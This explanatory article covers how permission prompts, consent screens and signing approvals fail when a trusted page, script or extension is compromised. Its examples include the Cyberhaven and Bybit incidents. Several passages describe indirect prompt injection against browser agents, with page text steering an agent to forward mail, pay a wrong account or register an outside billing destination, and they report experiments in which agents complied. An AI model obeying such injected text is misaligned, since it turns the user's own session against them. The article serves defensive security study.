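# User consent and permission prompts for AI agents that a compromised web page can redirect

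## What are permission prompts for, and what can a hijacked page do?

Browsers, operating systems and agent programs use permission prompts to ask the user before allowing an access or action. For example, a browser asks before a video-call site uses the camera, and a phone asks before an app reads the user's location. A prompt works as intended when the site it names is the one that will use the access and the person answering has read it. An attacker who takes over a page the user trusts can receive access that the user meant for the page's owner. An AI agent that clicks in the user's place may answer a prompt that no person has read.

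### What the browser and the site remember

W3C's *Permissions* (2025), a working draft of a web standard, describes how browsers handle permission prompts. It covers "powerful features", such as the camera, location and notifications, which can seriously affect privacy or security. For each site, the browser sets each feature's state to "granted", "denied" or "prompt". If a page asks for the camera while the state is "prompt", the browser asks the user and stores the answer. If the state is already "granted", the page gets the camera and the user may not be asked.

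A permission grant can last until the page closes, until the tab closes, for a fixed period, or indefinitely. A standing grant is a permission that stays in force after the user gives it. Someone who once let a video-call site use the camera may also have allowed it for every later visit, and for any code that gets onto the site in the meantime. Some browsers limit this by withdrawing grants from sites the user has not visited for some time.

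By default, the browser saves each answer to a permission prompt for an origin, a more precise unit than a "site". *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin as the scheme, host and port of a page. The scheme distinguishes encrypted from unencrypted connections, the host is the site's name, and the port number identifies a service on the server. Pages that differ only in their folder share an origin, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a page have different origins. The same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops a script from one origin from reading pages of another, also distinguishes pages by origin.

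The origin is too coarse a unit for some sites. Barth gives the example of a university that hosts all its students' pages on one host, so that every student's site has the same origin. Under the default rule, a visitor who allowed one student's page to use the camera would have allowed them all. Browsers do not divide an origin any further, so a script that runs in a page has the full authority of that page's origin, even if the page loaded it from another company's server.

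Sites need a way to recognise a returning user. After sign-in, the server commonly stores a random identifier in a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser keeps and sends back with later requests. The resulting signed-in state is called a session, and while it lasts the site treats each request as the user's own. The Internet Engineering Task Force's latest revision of the cookie standard, *Cookies* (2025), gives two weeks as a reasonable life for a typical session identifier. During that time the browser attaches the cookie without asking the user. As its own precaution, a bank may also require a further code before it moves money.

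### Agents, tools and injected text

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it take actions, step by step, to complete a user's task. It acts by calling functions known as tools. For example, if a user asks an agent to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved, the agent might call one tool to look up the new time in a calendar and another to send the message.

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates, often in the user's session. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes it as a loop in which the program converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns one or more actions, and the program carries them out in the browser. The loop then repeats with the resulting page. When the agent acts in the user's session, the site receives requests with a valid session, just as it would if the user had clicked.

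The model receives both the user's task and the web page as text, so an agent can follow text on the page as if it were the user's instruction. This is called indirect prompt injection. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel's reviews, and one reviewer has written a line telling the agent to forward the user's latest mail. An agent with a mail tool might obey that line.

### The confused deputy

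This weakness is older than the web. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to record which language features people used, so it gave the compiler the right to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the file for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write there and let it overwrite the file, so the billing information was lost.

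Restricting which file names the compiler accepts does not solve the problem. It cannot refuse names in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse names in its own directory either, since someone with legitimate access might want output there, and a list of sensitive files would need editing each time a new one appeared. Hardy points out that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written, and became wrong later, when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra right for a different purpose. The compiler then ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its user's and its own, and had no way to specify which one applied to a given file.

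A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on a target chosen by another party, without checking whether that authority should apply to that target. Tymshare first added a command that let the compiler select one of its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's remedy is the capability, a single item that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, so a user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give and cannot start the attack.

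Cross-site request forgery is the web's version. *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* (2025), a chapter of a university textbook, describes a user who signs in to a bank and then opens an attacker's page. That page makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer $1,000 to the attacker. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, as it does for any request to the bank, so the bank treats the request as the customer's. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the request does come from the customer's browser. The same-origin policy restricts what a page can read from another origin but mostly lets it send requests there. The attack fails silently for visitors who aren't signed in to that bank, so the attacker can leave the page up and wait for someone who is.

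The cookie standard explains the flaw much as Hardy would. The address in the request designates the target, the cookie supplies the authorization, and different parties can provide the two. Czeskis, Moshchuk and colleagues write that these attacks turn browsers into confused deputies. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks the problem third. Sites do have good defences. A server can require a secret value that only its own forms contain, or mark its cookie so that the browser withholds it from requests that begin on other sites. Both distinguish a forged request from one made through the genuine form. But a browser agent opens and fills in the genuine form, so, as Hossen notes, a defence that ties the request to that form cannot distinguish the agent's request from the user's.

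### An invoice for 240 euros

Suppose a user is signed in to mail and to a bank in one browser, and asks a browser agent to read a supplier's invoice page and pay the 240 euros due. Someone has replaced the supplier's account number on the page with another one, but everything else is genuine, including the amount. The agent reads the page, goes to the bank, enters the amount and the account number, and submits the transfer. This closely fits Hardy's pattern. The user's session supplies the authority, and the account number on the page corresponds to the file name in his example.

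The agent has not disobeyed anyone, because the user left the account number to the page and nothing in the task contradicts the false one. Hossen's experiments include a closely similar case, though they use test pages and concern access to an account rather than payments. In one task, the agent had to finish some pending setup work, but its instructions did not specify where the service should send the account's billing events. The page supplied a destination on an outside server. With no defence in place, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 registered that destination in all 20 runs.

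In another of Hossen's tests, the user's task did name the account, but the page asked the agent to approve a different one. Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs, and only a check on the server stopped it. GPT-5.5 submitted no approvals in 8 runs and reported the mismatch. The runs are few and use a single set of pages, so the rates mean little. Still, the result suggests that some models can catch a wrong account when the user has told them the right one. In the invoice case, the user has not done so.

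### Three positions for an attacker

Security engineers call a front end compromised when an attacker controls all or part of a page, script or extension that the user trusts. The amount of harm depends on exactly what the attacker controls.

The weakest attacker can only write text on a page, as anyone can who posts a review, comments on a shared document or opens a support ticket. Text alone cannot switch on a camera or submit a form, and it can only mislead a human reader, but it may be all the attacker needs against an agent. Hossen's attacker can write on one page that the agent will read, but cannot tamper with the user's task, the model, the browser or the network. The altered invoice also requires control of only one line of text.

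An attacker who can run code in the page is in a much stronger position. The attacker may get there through cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an outsider's script into a site's own pages and that MITRE ranks first on its list. Other routes are a tampered script that the page loads from elsewhere or a hijacked browser extension. A script in the page inherits everything the origin has, including standing permissions and the user's session. In Barth's example, a script that got into the page displaying a user's medical records could read them. Code in the supplier's page could change the account number after the user had looked at it, and code in the bank's page could change the transfer itself. An extension allowed to alter every page could do both.

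An attacker may also control what the user sees when asked to approve an action. In clickjacking, for example, the attacker's page loads a genuine page in a frame and disguises it so that the user's own click lands on a genuine button. Agent programs can also leave information out of the user's view. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, discusses MCP, a standard for connecting tools to language models. Each tool has a description that the model reads but that programs do not normally show to the user. Willison also reports a demonstration in which the approval box showed a harmless message while the rest of its contents were outside the visible part of the window. The usual defense is a trusted display, a part of the screen or a separate device that the page cannot draw on or alter.

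These positions can overlap. Someone who runs code in the bank's page also controls any confirmation screen the bank shows there. Someone who can only post a comment doesn't directly control any approval screen, but an agent that accepts the comment as true may repeat it when explaining its planned action to the user.

### Five questions to ask of a prompt

The MCP specification says there should always be a human in the loop who can deny a tool call, and Willison urges developers to treat that "should" as a "must". A program can follow the rule fully and still leave its user exposed, because having a person click does not settle any of the following.

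1. Who is really asking? A browser can name an origin correctly while an intruder's script makes the request. In the invoice case the agent asks to make the payment, but the account number comes from whoever altered the page.

2. Is the description true? "Pay the supplier 240 euros" is false if the account belongs to someone else, even when the program composed the sentence honestly from what the page contained. A prompt that shows the account number is accurate, and of little use to a user who does not know the supplier's number.

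3. Does the person examine it? People who answer many prompts, most of them harmless, look less closely at each one, a decline known as approval fatigue. If the agent itself presses the approval button, nobody examines anything.

4. Does the system carry out the action that the user approved? Between the click and the bank, code in a page may change the amount or the recipient. Binding is a technical guarantee that the action carried out is exactly the one shown and approved. It does nothing for a user who approved the wrong account in the first place.

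5. How far does the grant reach, and for how long? Approval of one transfer of 240 euros to one account limits the loss to 240 euros. Permission for the agent to use the bank account leaves every later payment open to whatever page the agent reads next, until the user withdraws it. The thing approved may also change in the meantime: Willison notes that a tool can replace its own description after the user has accepted it, and that some programs showed the first version and gave no notice of the next.

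## Do browser and system prompts protect users on a compromised site?

Suppose a user opens a video-call site for the first time and presses the button to join a meeting. A script in the page calls the browser's camera function. For some features, the browser first checks that the user has recently clicked or typed, so that a page cannot raise a prompt by itself. Not every feature has this check. Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026) describes location prompts that can appear as soon as a page loads. For the camera, the browser shows a prompt that names the site and offers to allow or block access. If the user allows it, the page gets the camera, and the browser typically reuses that answer at the next request (Nomoto, Watanabe and colleagues, *Browser Permission Mechanisms Demystified*, 2023).

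### What an intruder in the page gains

An intruder who gets a script into the video-call page benefits at nearly every step. A check for a recent click does not show what the user meant to do, so the script only has to wait until the user presses something. *Aware preventing abuse of privacy sensitive sensors via operation bindings* describes a related weakness in systems that approve whatever request follows a click. A malicious program can use a click meant for another program by submitting its request first.

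The prompt correctly names the video-call site, because the script runs in that site's origin, but this doesn't protect the user. Ordinary pages contain many scripts from other companies. According to *COOKIEGUARD* (2024), developers load these scripts into the main page because functions such as tracking mouse movements do not work in a separate frame. A user who trusts the video-call company and reads the prompt carefully will still give camera access to whoever controls one of those scripts.

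If the browser has saved an earlier "yes", no prompt appears. Nomoto and colleagues point out that pages in many browsers can also check the state of a permission without raising a prompt. An intruder's script could therefore tell which visitors would see no prompt if it switched on the camera.

In *Websites Ask for Permissions and Attack Forgiveness*, first published in Wired in November 2019, Olejnik wrote that anyone who breaches a site and controls its content can use every feature that any of its users has allowed. The intruder could turn on webcams or send notifications that link to malware but seem to come from a source the user trusts. Olejnik knew of no such case at the time, but he cited breaches at Ticketmaster and British Airways as evidence that attackers do get control of large sites. He advised site owners to track how many users have granted them permissions, since that number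 measures what a breach would expose.

A stored refusal still protects the user. If the user blocked location requests before the site was compromised, a malicious script can't get their location. It also can't use a permission that expired when the user closed the tab. But these permissions cover only cameras, location, notifications and similar features. A bank transfer by a signed-in customer is an ordinary web request, so a malicious script in the bank's page needs only the customer's session to make one, and no browser prompt appears.

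### Keeping the page away from the prompt

Developers often propose letting a site explain in the prompt why it wants the camera. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, does not allow this. Its *Security Considerations for Browser UI* explains that attackers could use the same space to persuade users to grant a permission they would otherwise refuse. The rule keeps the prompt's own text reliable, but a compromised page can still display any explanation around the prompt, and the user will probably read the two together.

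Chromium's engineers worry more about real prompts that a page has partly covered than about fake ones. Clicking a fake camera prompt grants nothing, however convincing it looks. But if a page can cover the site name in a real prompt with a different name, the user may give access to the wrong site. Browsers therefore try to draw their controls where page content can't reach, above or overlapping the boundary between the page and the browser's toolbar. Chromium's research found that users don't understand this boundary well, and that familiarity and visual cues such as logos matter more to them than position.

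The prompt also has to resist misdirected clicks. A page can get someone clicking fast in one spot, perhaps in a game, and raise the prompt there just before the next click. Chromium recommends three defences:

- No accept button should be selected in advance, because a user who is hitting the Enter key would press it.
- Where possible, granting a permission should take two clicks in different places.
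- Failing that, the button should stay inactive for a moment after it appears. Chrome has a component that ignores input for the first 500 milliseconds, and uses about three seconds for full-page warnings.

According to the same document, many parts of the browser's interface remain open to such attacks. These defences matter most when a page needs to hide who is asking. An intruder in the video-call page has less need to do so, because the prompt shows a name the user trusts.

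### Twenty-two browsers compared

How long a permission lasts depends heavily on the browser. Nomoto and colleagues built PERMIUM, a program that operates browsers by clicking their buttons much as a person would. They ran it on Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Brave under Windows, Linux, macOS, Android and iOS, and on Safari under macOS and iOS, for 22 combinations in all. They tested camera, microphone, location and notification permissions in six scenarios and found 191 inconsistencies that could put privacy at risk, with at least one in every browser.

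An intruder would inherit any permissions the browser had saved for the site. After a restart, Chrome and Edge kept permissions for all four features on every system except iOS. Brave kept none of them outside iOS, and desktop Firefox kept only notifications. A script that got into the video-call site a month after the user's first meeting could have opened the camera in Chrome without asking the user, but would have had to ask again in Brave.

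Clearing browsing data may not remove the permissions a user has granted. In desktop Firefox, it left camera and microphone grants in place, though more than 70% of respondents to an accompanying survey (232 valid responses) expected it to remove permissions.

The study also found that in Firefox and Brave on iOS and in Safari on macOS, a page in a background tab could raise a prompt that appeared over the tab the user was looking at. The prompt named the background site but could seem to come from the visible one, so an attacker could exploit the user's trust in a site without compromising it.

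Nomoto and colleagues tested whether people notice which site is asking for permission by showing 99 participants in Japan pictures of smartphone screens. When a restaurant's site asked for permission on its own page, 67 named the restaurant as the source. When a prompt from a hidden tab appeared over Google search results, none identified the hidden site, and 89 thought Google was asking.

The paper's introduction says that the attack succeeds more than 55% of the time, which overstates the evidence. The researchers counted the participants who neither always allow nor always block permission requests, who misread the source of the prompt, and who said they decide based on which site is asking. Of 99 participants, 54 met all three conditions. Because the researchers did not watch anyone grant a permission, this figure is better read as the share of people the attack might work on.

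The tests used browser versions from 2021, so the counts do not describe today's browsers. After the researchers reported their findings in August 2022, Brave fixed two of the problems, Microsoft said it was working on a fix, and Google, Mozilla and Apple were reviewing the report. Among other changes, the paper recommends that grants expire after a set period and that a prompt from a background tab wait until the user returns to it. Both would help on or near a compromised site.

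### Extensions and the next update

A browser extension is a small program that runs inside the browser, such as an ad blocker or a grammar checker. It usually requests far broader permissions than a website does, and requests them only once. *Understanding Users’ Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions* (Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues, 2021) found that 47 of the 50 most downloaded Firefox extensions requested access to the user's data on all websites. Users had to accept every permission an extension requested in order to install it. Most browsers use the extension system that Chrome introduced in 2009. Its designers assumed that extension developers mean well but write buggy code, so the system protects extensions from malicious sites but does not protect users from malicious extensions. A well-meant extension becomes malicious when an attacker takes over its updates.

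If an extension update adds a permission that carries a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, according to Chrome for Developers' *Permission warning guidelines*. A single new address can trigger this, as Oliver Dunk of the Chrome team told a developer who complained that a small release had switched off his extension (*My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, Idrees, 2025). In another thread, *Extension new permissions* (Lobanov, 2025), Dunk explains that no prompt appears if the user has already consented to something wider. An extension that already has access to all websites can therefore use that access for something entirely different in its next version without a prompt, because Chrome compares the permissions and not the code's purpose.

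Attackers used this gap in December 2024 against Cyberhaven, a security company whose extension guards against data leaks. According to a preliminary analysis published three days after the attack began (Cyberhaven, 2024), an employee followed a phishing email to a page on Google's own site that asks users whether an outside application may access their account. The employee approved an application named "Privacy Policy Extension", which gave the attacker the right to publish new versions of Cyberhaven's extension. The employee had a second sign-in factor and Google's Advanced Protection turned on, but Google did not ask for the second factor.

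The attacker added code to a copy of the clean extension and uploaded it to the Chrome Web Store, where it passed the security review. On the machines Cyberhaven examined, when a signed-in user visited Facebook, the added code sent the attacker the user's access token, cookies, and details of business and advertising accounts. It also checked the page for QR codes when the user clicked, which Cyberhaven believes was a way around further security checks.

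Ting (2024), the company's chief executive, writes in *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it* that the malicious code was active for just over 25 hours, from early on 25 December, and affected browsers that updated themselves in that period. Ting also writes that the attacker compromised the employee's credentials, but according to the analysis they were never compromised. The analysis is more detailed, and if it is right, the attack began with a genuine consent prompt that a person answered.

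Nobody using the extension saw any such prompt. The malicious version relied on permissions typically used for preventing data loss, according to *Cyberhaven Extension Compromise Part of Broader Campaign Affecting Multiple Chrome Extensions* by RH-ISAC, an organisation through which companies share security information. RH-ISAC says the update spread automatically to about 400,000 users. Cyberhaven says only part of its customer base received it, so 400,000 may be closer to the number of people who had the extension installed. Across the wider campaign, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) counted at least 36 compromised extensions with about 2.6 million users in total.

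Chrome users can reduce this exposure. Chrome for Developers' *User controls for host permissions* describes settings that let an extension run on all the sites it requested, on chosen sites, or only when the user clicks it. With the last setting, a hijacked update gets temporary access to the site where the user clicks. This setting suits a tool used occasionally, such as a translator, but not an extension that has to watch every page for leaking data or an extension-based AI agent that works across many sites.

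### Prompts from the operating system

Operating systems grant permissions to programs, while browsers grant them to origins. The first video call in a new browser on a Mac can therefore raise two prompts, one from macOS to let the browser use the camera and one from the browser to let the site use it. Once the user accepts the macOS prompt, macOS does not distinguish between pages in that browser. Its prompt stops a newly installed program from opening the camera unnoticed, but not a hijacked page in a browser that already has camera access.

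Windows asks for approval when a program needs administrator rights, for instance to install software for every user of the machine. By default, it dims the screen and shows the prompt on a "secure desktop", a separate display that ordinary programs cannot draw on or send clicks to. This trusted display protects against covered prompts and faked clicks much more thoroughly than a half-second delay can. But an attacker often doesn't need administrator rights. Code running with the user's ordinary rights can typically read the user's documents, and a browser extension can act in the user's signed-in accounts without changing Windows. A hijacked update to a trusted program may also request administrator rights under that program's usual name.

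In 2012, when Roesner, Kohno and colleagues reviewed the systems of the day in *User-Driven Access Control*, Android apps listed their permissions at installation and then held them permanently. Android now asks while the app is running, and for the camera, microphone or location, the user can allow access once or only while using the app. A one-time grant leaves fewer permissions for a later intruder to use. The run-time prompt still depends on the user knowing which app is asking, and the user can be mistaken. Nomoto and colleagues cite an attack by Tuncay and others in which a transparent malicious app lay over a legitimate one and improperly obtained permissions.

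Neither Android nor macOS can detect what happens inside a trusted program. Once a user allows a browser to use location, the system will not show the permission prompt again if an attacker takes over a page in that browser.

### Choosing the object as the grant

Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt* says that a prompt is meant to ensure that access matches the user's intent. This is difficult when the browser cannot infer that intent from the user's actions. Chen and Harbach (2023), both at Google, concede in *Looking beyond Prompts for Permissions in Chrome* that the industry has "collectively punted responsibility for that decision to users" and relied almost entirely on prompts.

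In 2012, Roesner and colleagues proposed treating a user's ordinary actions as permission. In their design, an app that wants to take photographs cannot draw its own camera button. It leaves a space where the operating system places a button belonging to a trusted component that controls the camera. When the user presses the button, that component immediately takes one picture and hands it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it can't save the permission for later, when the camera points at something else.

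The design depends on the user seeing the real button and pressing it deliberately. The system keeps apps from altering the button's appearance, disables it if anything covers part of it, and activates it only after it has been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds. Programs cannot generate clicks on it. An advertisement inside a page cannot show such a button unless the outer page allows it, because users might think the request came from the outer page.

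For longer tasks such as recording video, the user presses once to start and again to stop. The researchers studied 100 popular Android apps and found that 62% of the 143 accesses they observed could have followed directly from something the user pressed. By their count, only five of the apps needed permanent access to work. They also analysed 70 known browser flaws that involved access to users' devices or data, and judged that the design would have prevented 61 of them. They did not test this by attacking the prototype.

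If this camera button is in the hijacked video-call page, the intruder's script cannot take a picture until the user presses it, and each press allows only one picture. The intruder does receive that picture, because the script runs as part of the page that receives it. The script can also show the user a false reason to press the button. Roesner and colleagues acknowledge this kind of trick, giving the example of a noughts-and-crosses game whose squares are location buttons. They leave aside whether the user has mistaken a malicious app for a legitimate one. A live video call gives the intruder more than a photograph does, since the access has to last as long as the call.

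Chrome has adopted part of the idea. Since version 144, released in January 2026, a site can include a location button whose appearance the browser controls. According to Chrome for Developers, the text must contrast with its background, the button cannot be transparent, and the site cannot shrink or distort it freely. Google first tested a more general permission button. With that button, the user clicks and then confirms in a prompt that the browser draws, according to Chromium's *Technical README*. Under the draft specification from WICG, a group that develops early proposals for web standards, a page cannot change a valid camera button into a location button.

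The trial results mostly concern convenience. Zoom reported 46.9% fewer errors in starting the camera or microphone, and an Italian property site saw 20% more successful location requests. But W3C's *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024) reports an early result that more users chose to grant access only once when they had the button. Fewer people would then have a standing grant that an intruder could use.

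On a hijacked page, though, Chrome's button is weaker than the 2012 design. If the user has already granted location permanently, the element can fetch the location as soon as the page loads, without a click. The older script function also still works, so an intruder doesn't need to use the button. The button also offers people who once blocked the site a quick way to reverse that decision, which is helpful on an honest site but gives an intruder on a compromised one another chance to get access that would otherwise have stayed blocked.

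The file picker is the oldest and most familiar example of a user granting access by choosing something. When a site requests a document, the browser opens a window that the page cannot read, and the user selects a file. The page receives that file and no information about the rest of the disk. This closely resembles Hardy's capability because the page cannot name a different file and have the browser fetch it with the user's authority. At a standards meeting recorded in W3C (2023), a participant from Apple said she would rather add a file picker to the web than create a general permission to "get access to file".

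On a compromised site, the picker limits the loss to what the user selects. Someone who uploads a tax return to an accountant's hijacked page exposes the return but not the photographs in the next folder. A folder picker would expose everything in the chosen folder, and if the site keeps that access for later visits, the access becomes another standing grant. The picker also doesn't check what a file contains. If the user picks the altered invoice from the earlier example and uploads it to a payment service, the browser sends it with the wrong account number in it.

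## What if the page misdescribes what the user is approving?

A web page can misrepresent what a "yes" will do even when the prompt is genuine and the user answers it deliberately. Some of the most expensive examples come from cryptocurrency, where people approve transactions by signing them. A wallet, which may be a browser extension or a separate device, holds the user's private key, a secret number used to produce signatures. To move the user's funds, a site sends the wallet a block of data, which the wallet asks the user to approve. If the user approves, the wallet signs the data, and the network carries out whatever the signature covers.

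A signature is valid only for the exact data the wallet signed, so changing the amount or recipient afterwards invalidates it. This ensures that the action carried out is the one the user signed. Binding also requires that what the user sees matches what they sign. Cryptography alone cannot guarantee this, because users often learn what a transaction does from the page rather than the wallet.

### What Bybit's signers saw and signed

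On 21 February 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit tried to move ether from a "cold" wallet, which held reserves, to a "warm" one. At least three people had to sign, and they did so through the website of Safe, a popular service for wallets that need several signatures. The transaction they signed gave control of the cold wallet to attackers, who emptied it. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at more than $1.4 billion, including 401,347 ether. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record until October 2026, when Binance lost an estimated $6.3 billion, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026).

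Bybit hired two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, to investigate. Richardson (2025), in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*, quotes their finding that someone appears to have replaced a script on Safe's site on 19 February, two days before the theft. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) describes Sygnia's interim report. The added code ran only for transactions from Bybit's wallet or one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. Sygnia found the script on every machine the signers had used, but no sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. The attackers restored clean files two minutes after the transaction went through.

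Safe traced the attack to a developer's laptop. The attackers also hijacked session tokens for Safe's Amazon cloud account and used them to bypass its multi-factor sign-in, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025). The Safe Ecosystem Foundation says outside researchers found no vulnerability in Safe's contracts or its website's source code, but this didn't protect the signers because their browsers had loaded an altered script.

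Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises what he said in a livestream two hours after the theft. The page was at Safe's real web address and showed the correct destination and transaction data, but it then sent different data to his Ledger, a signing device with its own screen. Zhou said he did not check the data on that screen before signing.

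No public record shows exactly what each signer's device displayed, so Rivas and colleagues reconstructed it. They compared the intended and substituted transactions in MetaMask, a common browser wallet, and showed how such a request appears on a Trezor signing device. Both transactions consisted largely of long strings of code. The most important difference was in a field called "operation", which is normally 0 for a transfer of ether but was 1 in the substituted transaction. A value of 1 lets code from another address run with the wallet's authority. The attackers' code used that authority to replace the program that controlled the wallet.

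A signer who understood the field might still have approved the transaction, since Bybit had signed a legitimate one with the same setting that January. CertiK adds that the data looked like a simple transfer rather than a change to the wallet's program. The transaction used a format called EIP-712, which labels the fields in a signing request so that people can read them. The labels covered the outer fields but not the instruction inside one of them. Users whose devices don't support the format have to approve data they cannot read, which is called blind signing.

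CertiK blames the Bybit loss partly on the signer who neglected to check his device. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) says the signers could not see what they were signing, because of the altered interface and the limits of blind signing. Trail of Bits has the better case. Rivas and colleagues agree that reviewing the operation field and the data could have prevented the theft, but this required an expert who already suspected the page.

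Requiring three signatures did not help either, because all the signers relied on the same page. After each signature, the script put the original details back, so Rivas and colleagues assume that the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. Safe's server accepted the original details even though the signature did not match them, but it now rejects such mismatches.

CertiK compares the Bybit theft with one at Radiant Capital in October 2024, which cost about $50 million. There too, Safe's page showed legitimate data while the hardware wallets received something else, and neither manual reviews nor transaction simulations revealed the difference. Radiant's attackers had infected several developers' computers, whereas Bybit's controlled one script on a page the signers trusted, without compromising the signers' computers.

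### A truthful prompt at BadgerDAO

An earlier theft shows that a prompt can fail even when its contents are accurate. BadgerDAO ran a service that paid interest on cryptocurrency deposits. Such services often ask for a token approval, a signed permission for a program to move one type of token out of the user's account. Microsoft's *Ice phishing on the blockchain* (2022) explains how an attacker exploited these approvals in late 2021. The attacker obtained a key to Badger's account at Cloudflare, which helps deliver websites, and used it to add a script to Badger's site. The script asked visitors to approve the attacker's account as the spender of their tokens. It selected visitors by their balances and was not always present.

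The attacker collected approvals from 10 November and began to drain accounts in earnest on 2 December, taking $121 million from almost 200 accounts within ten hours. CoinDesk (2021), which summarises Badger's own report, puts the theft at $130 million but says that about $9 million was recoverable because it had not left Badger's vaults. Each approval remained valid after the victim gave it, so the attacker could wait until there were enough of them and then take the money without any further action from the victims.

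Microsoft illustrates the weakness with an approval prompt from Uniswap, an unrelated exchange. The prompt shows the spender's 42-character address, but the user cannot tell whether it belongs to Uniswap or to an attacker. A similar prompt would have shown a Badger customer the attacker's address. Badger's customers needed to know only whose address they were approving, while Bybit's signers had to work out what their transaction would do. But Badger's customers could not rely on the site to identify the address, because it was displaying false information.

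Microsoft advises users to check the address against other sources, but concedes that this puts "a lot of burden on the users". It also wrote a detector for accounts that gather approvals for several kinds of token. Run on the records of the Badger theft, the detector raised alerts on 20 and 21 November, well before the main theft. Microsoft had designed it after studying this attack, so the result is little evidence of how many false alarms it would raise or how well it would catch a different attacker.

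### Consent phishing

Ordinary online accounts have a similar weakness. Google, Microsoft and other companies let people connect outside applications to their accounts, such as a scheduling service that reads their calendar. The user signs in on the company's own site and sees a consent screen that names the application and lists the access it requests. If the user accepts, the company gives the application an access token, a credential that lets it use the account without the password.

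In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application and sends people to the real consent screen with a false explanation. The usual advice to check the web address does not help, because the address is correct. A second sign-in factor doesn't help either, because the real user is signing in. The token the application receives can give it ongoing access, and changing the password does not necessarily end that access.

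The list of permissions is the most reliable part of the consent screen because the company that writes it also enforces it. The application's name is less reliable because the developer chooses it. In May 2017, a fake "Google Docs" application requested access to people's mail and contacts through Google's own consent screen. The "Privacy Policy Extension" in the Cyberhaven attack also had a harmless-sounding name.

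Companies can verify an application's publisher and show the result on the consent screen. This helps a user who knows which publisher to expect, but a verified publisher can still misuse the access or lose control of its own systems. An employer can also limit staff to applications that an administrator has approved. Someone with more time to examine the application then makes the decision, and neither an employee nor a browser agent working in the employee's account can any longer accept an unknown application with one click.

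### A separate screen

If an attacker controls the page, the user needs to read the transaction somewhere else. *Towards Secure Decentralized Applications and Consensus Protocols in Blockchains* (2025) explains why a separate wallet program on the same computer isn't enough. An attacker who has tampered with the first program may also have tampered with the wallet, and then both would show legitimate details while the transaction contained something else. The paper therefore requires a hardware wallet with its own display. The private key never leaves the device, and the user signs only if the details on the device match those on the computer.

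For a simple payment, this trusted display lets the user verify the amount and the recipient's address, so it reliably exposes a page that shows one payment and requests another. But if the page openly displays the attacker's address, as in the altered invoice, the device shows the same address and the user sees no mismatch. To detect the fraud, the user would need to have the right address from another source.

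The comparison also fails when the user can't read one side of it. At Bybit, the page described a transfer in familiar terms, but the matching entry on a signing device would have been mostly code. In *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, Qin and Duan (2026) surveyed 50 people, most of them experienced wallet users, about how they handle such requests. While 78% said they checked the token amount and 71% the recipient's address, far fewer said they checked technical fields such as the expiry time. When asked what they relied on, 64% said they mainly trusted a familiar wallet or brand, and only 32% said they used contract data they could verify.

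Qin and Duan then showed 30 people eight simulated wallet requests. Fourteen agreed to sign a normal login, 12 agreed to sign a phishing request, and 13 accepted a suspicious contract. On average, participants rated the phishing request slightly less risky than the login. The sample was small and nobody had money at stake, so the exact figures matter less than the lack of a clear difference between the safe request and the dangerous ones.

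One remedy is to translate the signing request into plain language. Qin and Duan built a prototype that does this, telling the user, for instance, that they are allowing a named service to spend up to 100 units of a currency. It also flags risks such as an approval with no spending limit. In an experiment with 128 people, those who used the prototype identified risky requests more accurately than those with a standard wallet screen, and reported less mental effort. But the user also has to trust the translation. If the translation software runs on a computer that the attacker controls, or does not recognise an unusual contract, it could make a bad transaction look safer than the untranslated request would.

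Rivas and colleagues suggest allowing fewer kinds of transaction. Bybit mostly needed to transfer ether and other tokens, but its wallet could also run arbitrary outside code. A simpler wallet program that permitted only transfers would have let the signing devices show a readable request every time and had no setting that let outside code take control. This looks like the stronger remedy for a company that makes the same few kinds of payment every week, though a person who uses many different services would find it harder to adopt.

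### Codes tied to the amount and payee

European Union law already applies part of the principle to banks. Technical standards under the payment services directive, PSD2, require an authentication code to be specific to the amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes. This is called dynamic linking. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) cites it as the regulated counterpart of what Bybit lacked.

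Suppose a customer enters a payment on a bank's website and the bank asks for approval in its phone app. The app shows the amount and the recipient, and the resulting code works only for that payment. If a malicious script in the bank's page changes the recipient after the customer approves, the bank rejects the code. If the script changes the recipient earlier, the app shows the false recipient and the customer has a chance to notice. An ordinary one-time code protects much less. It proves that the customer is present but isn't tied to a particular payment, so a malicious script could use it for a different one.

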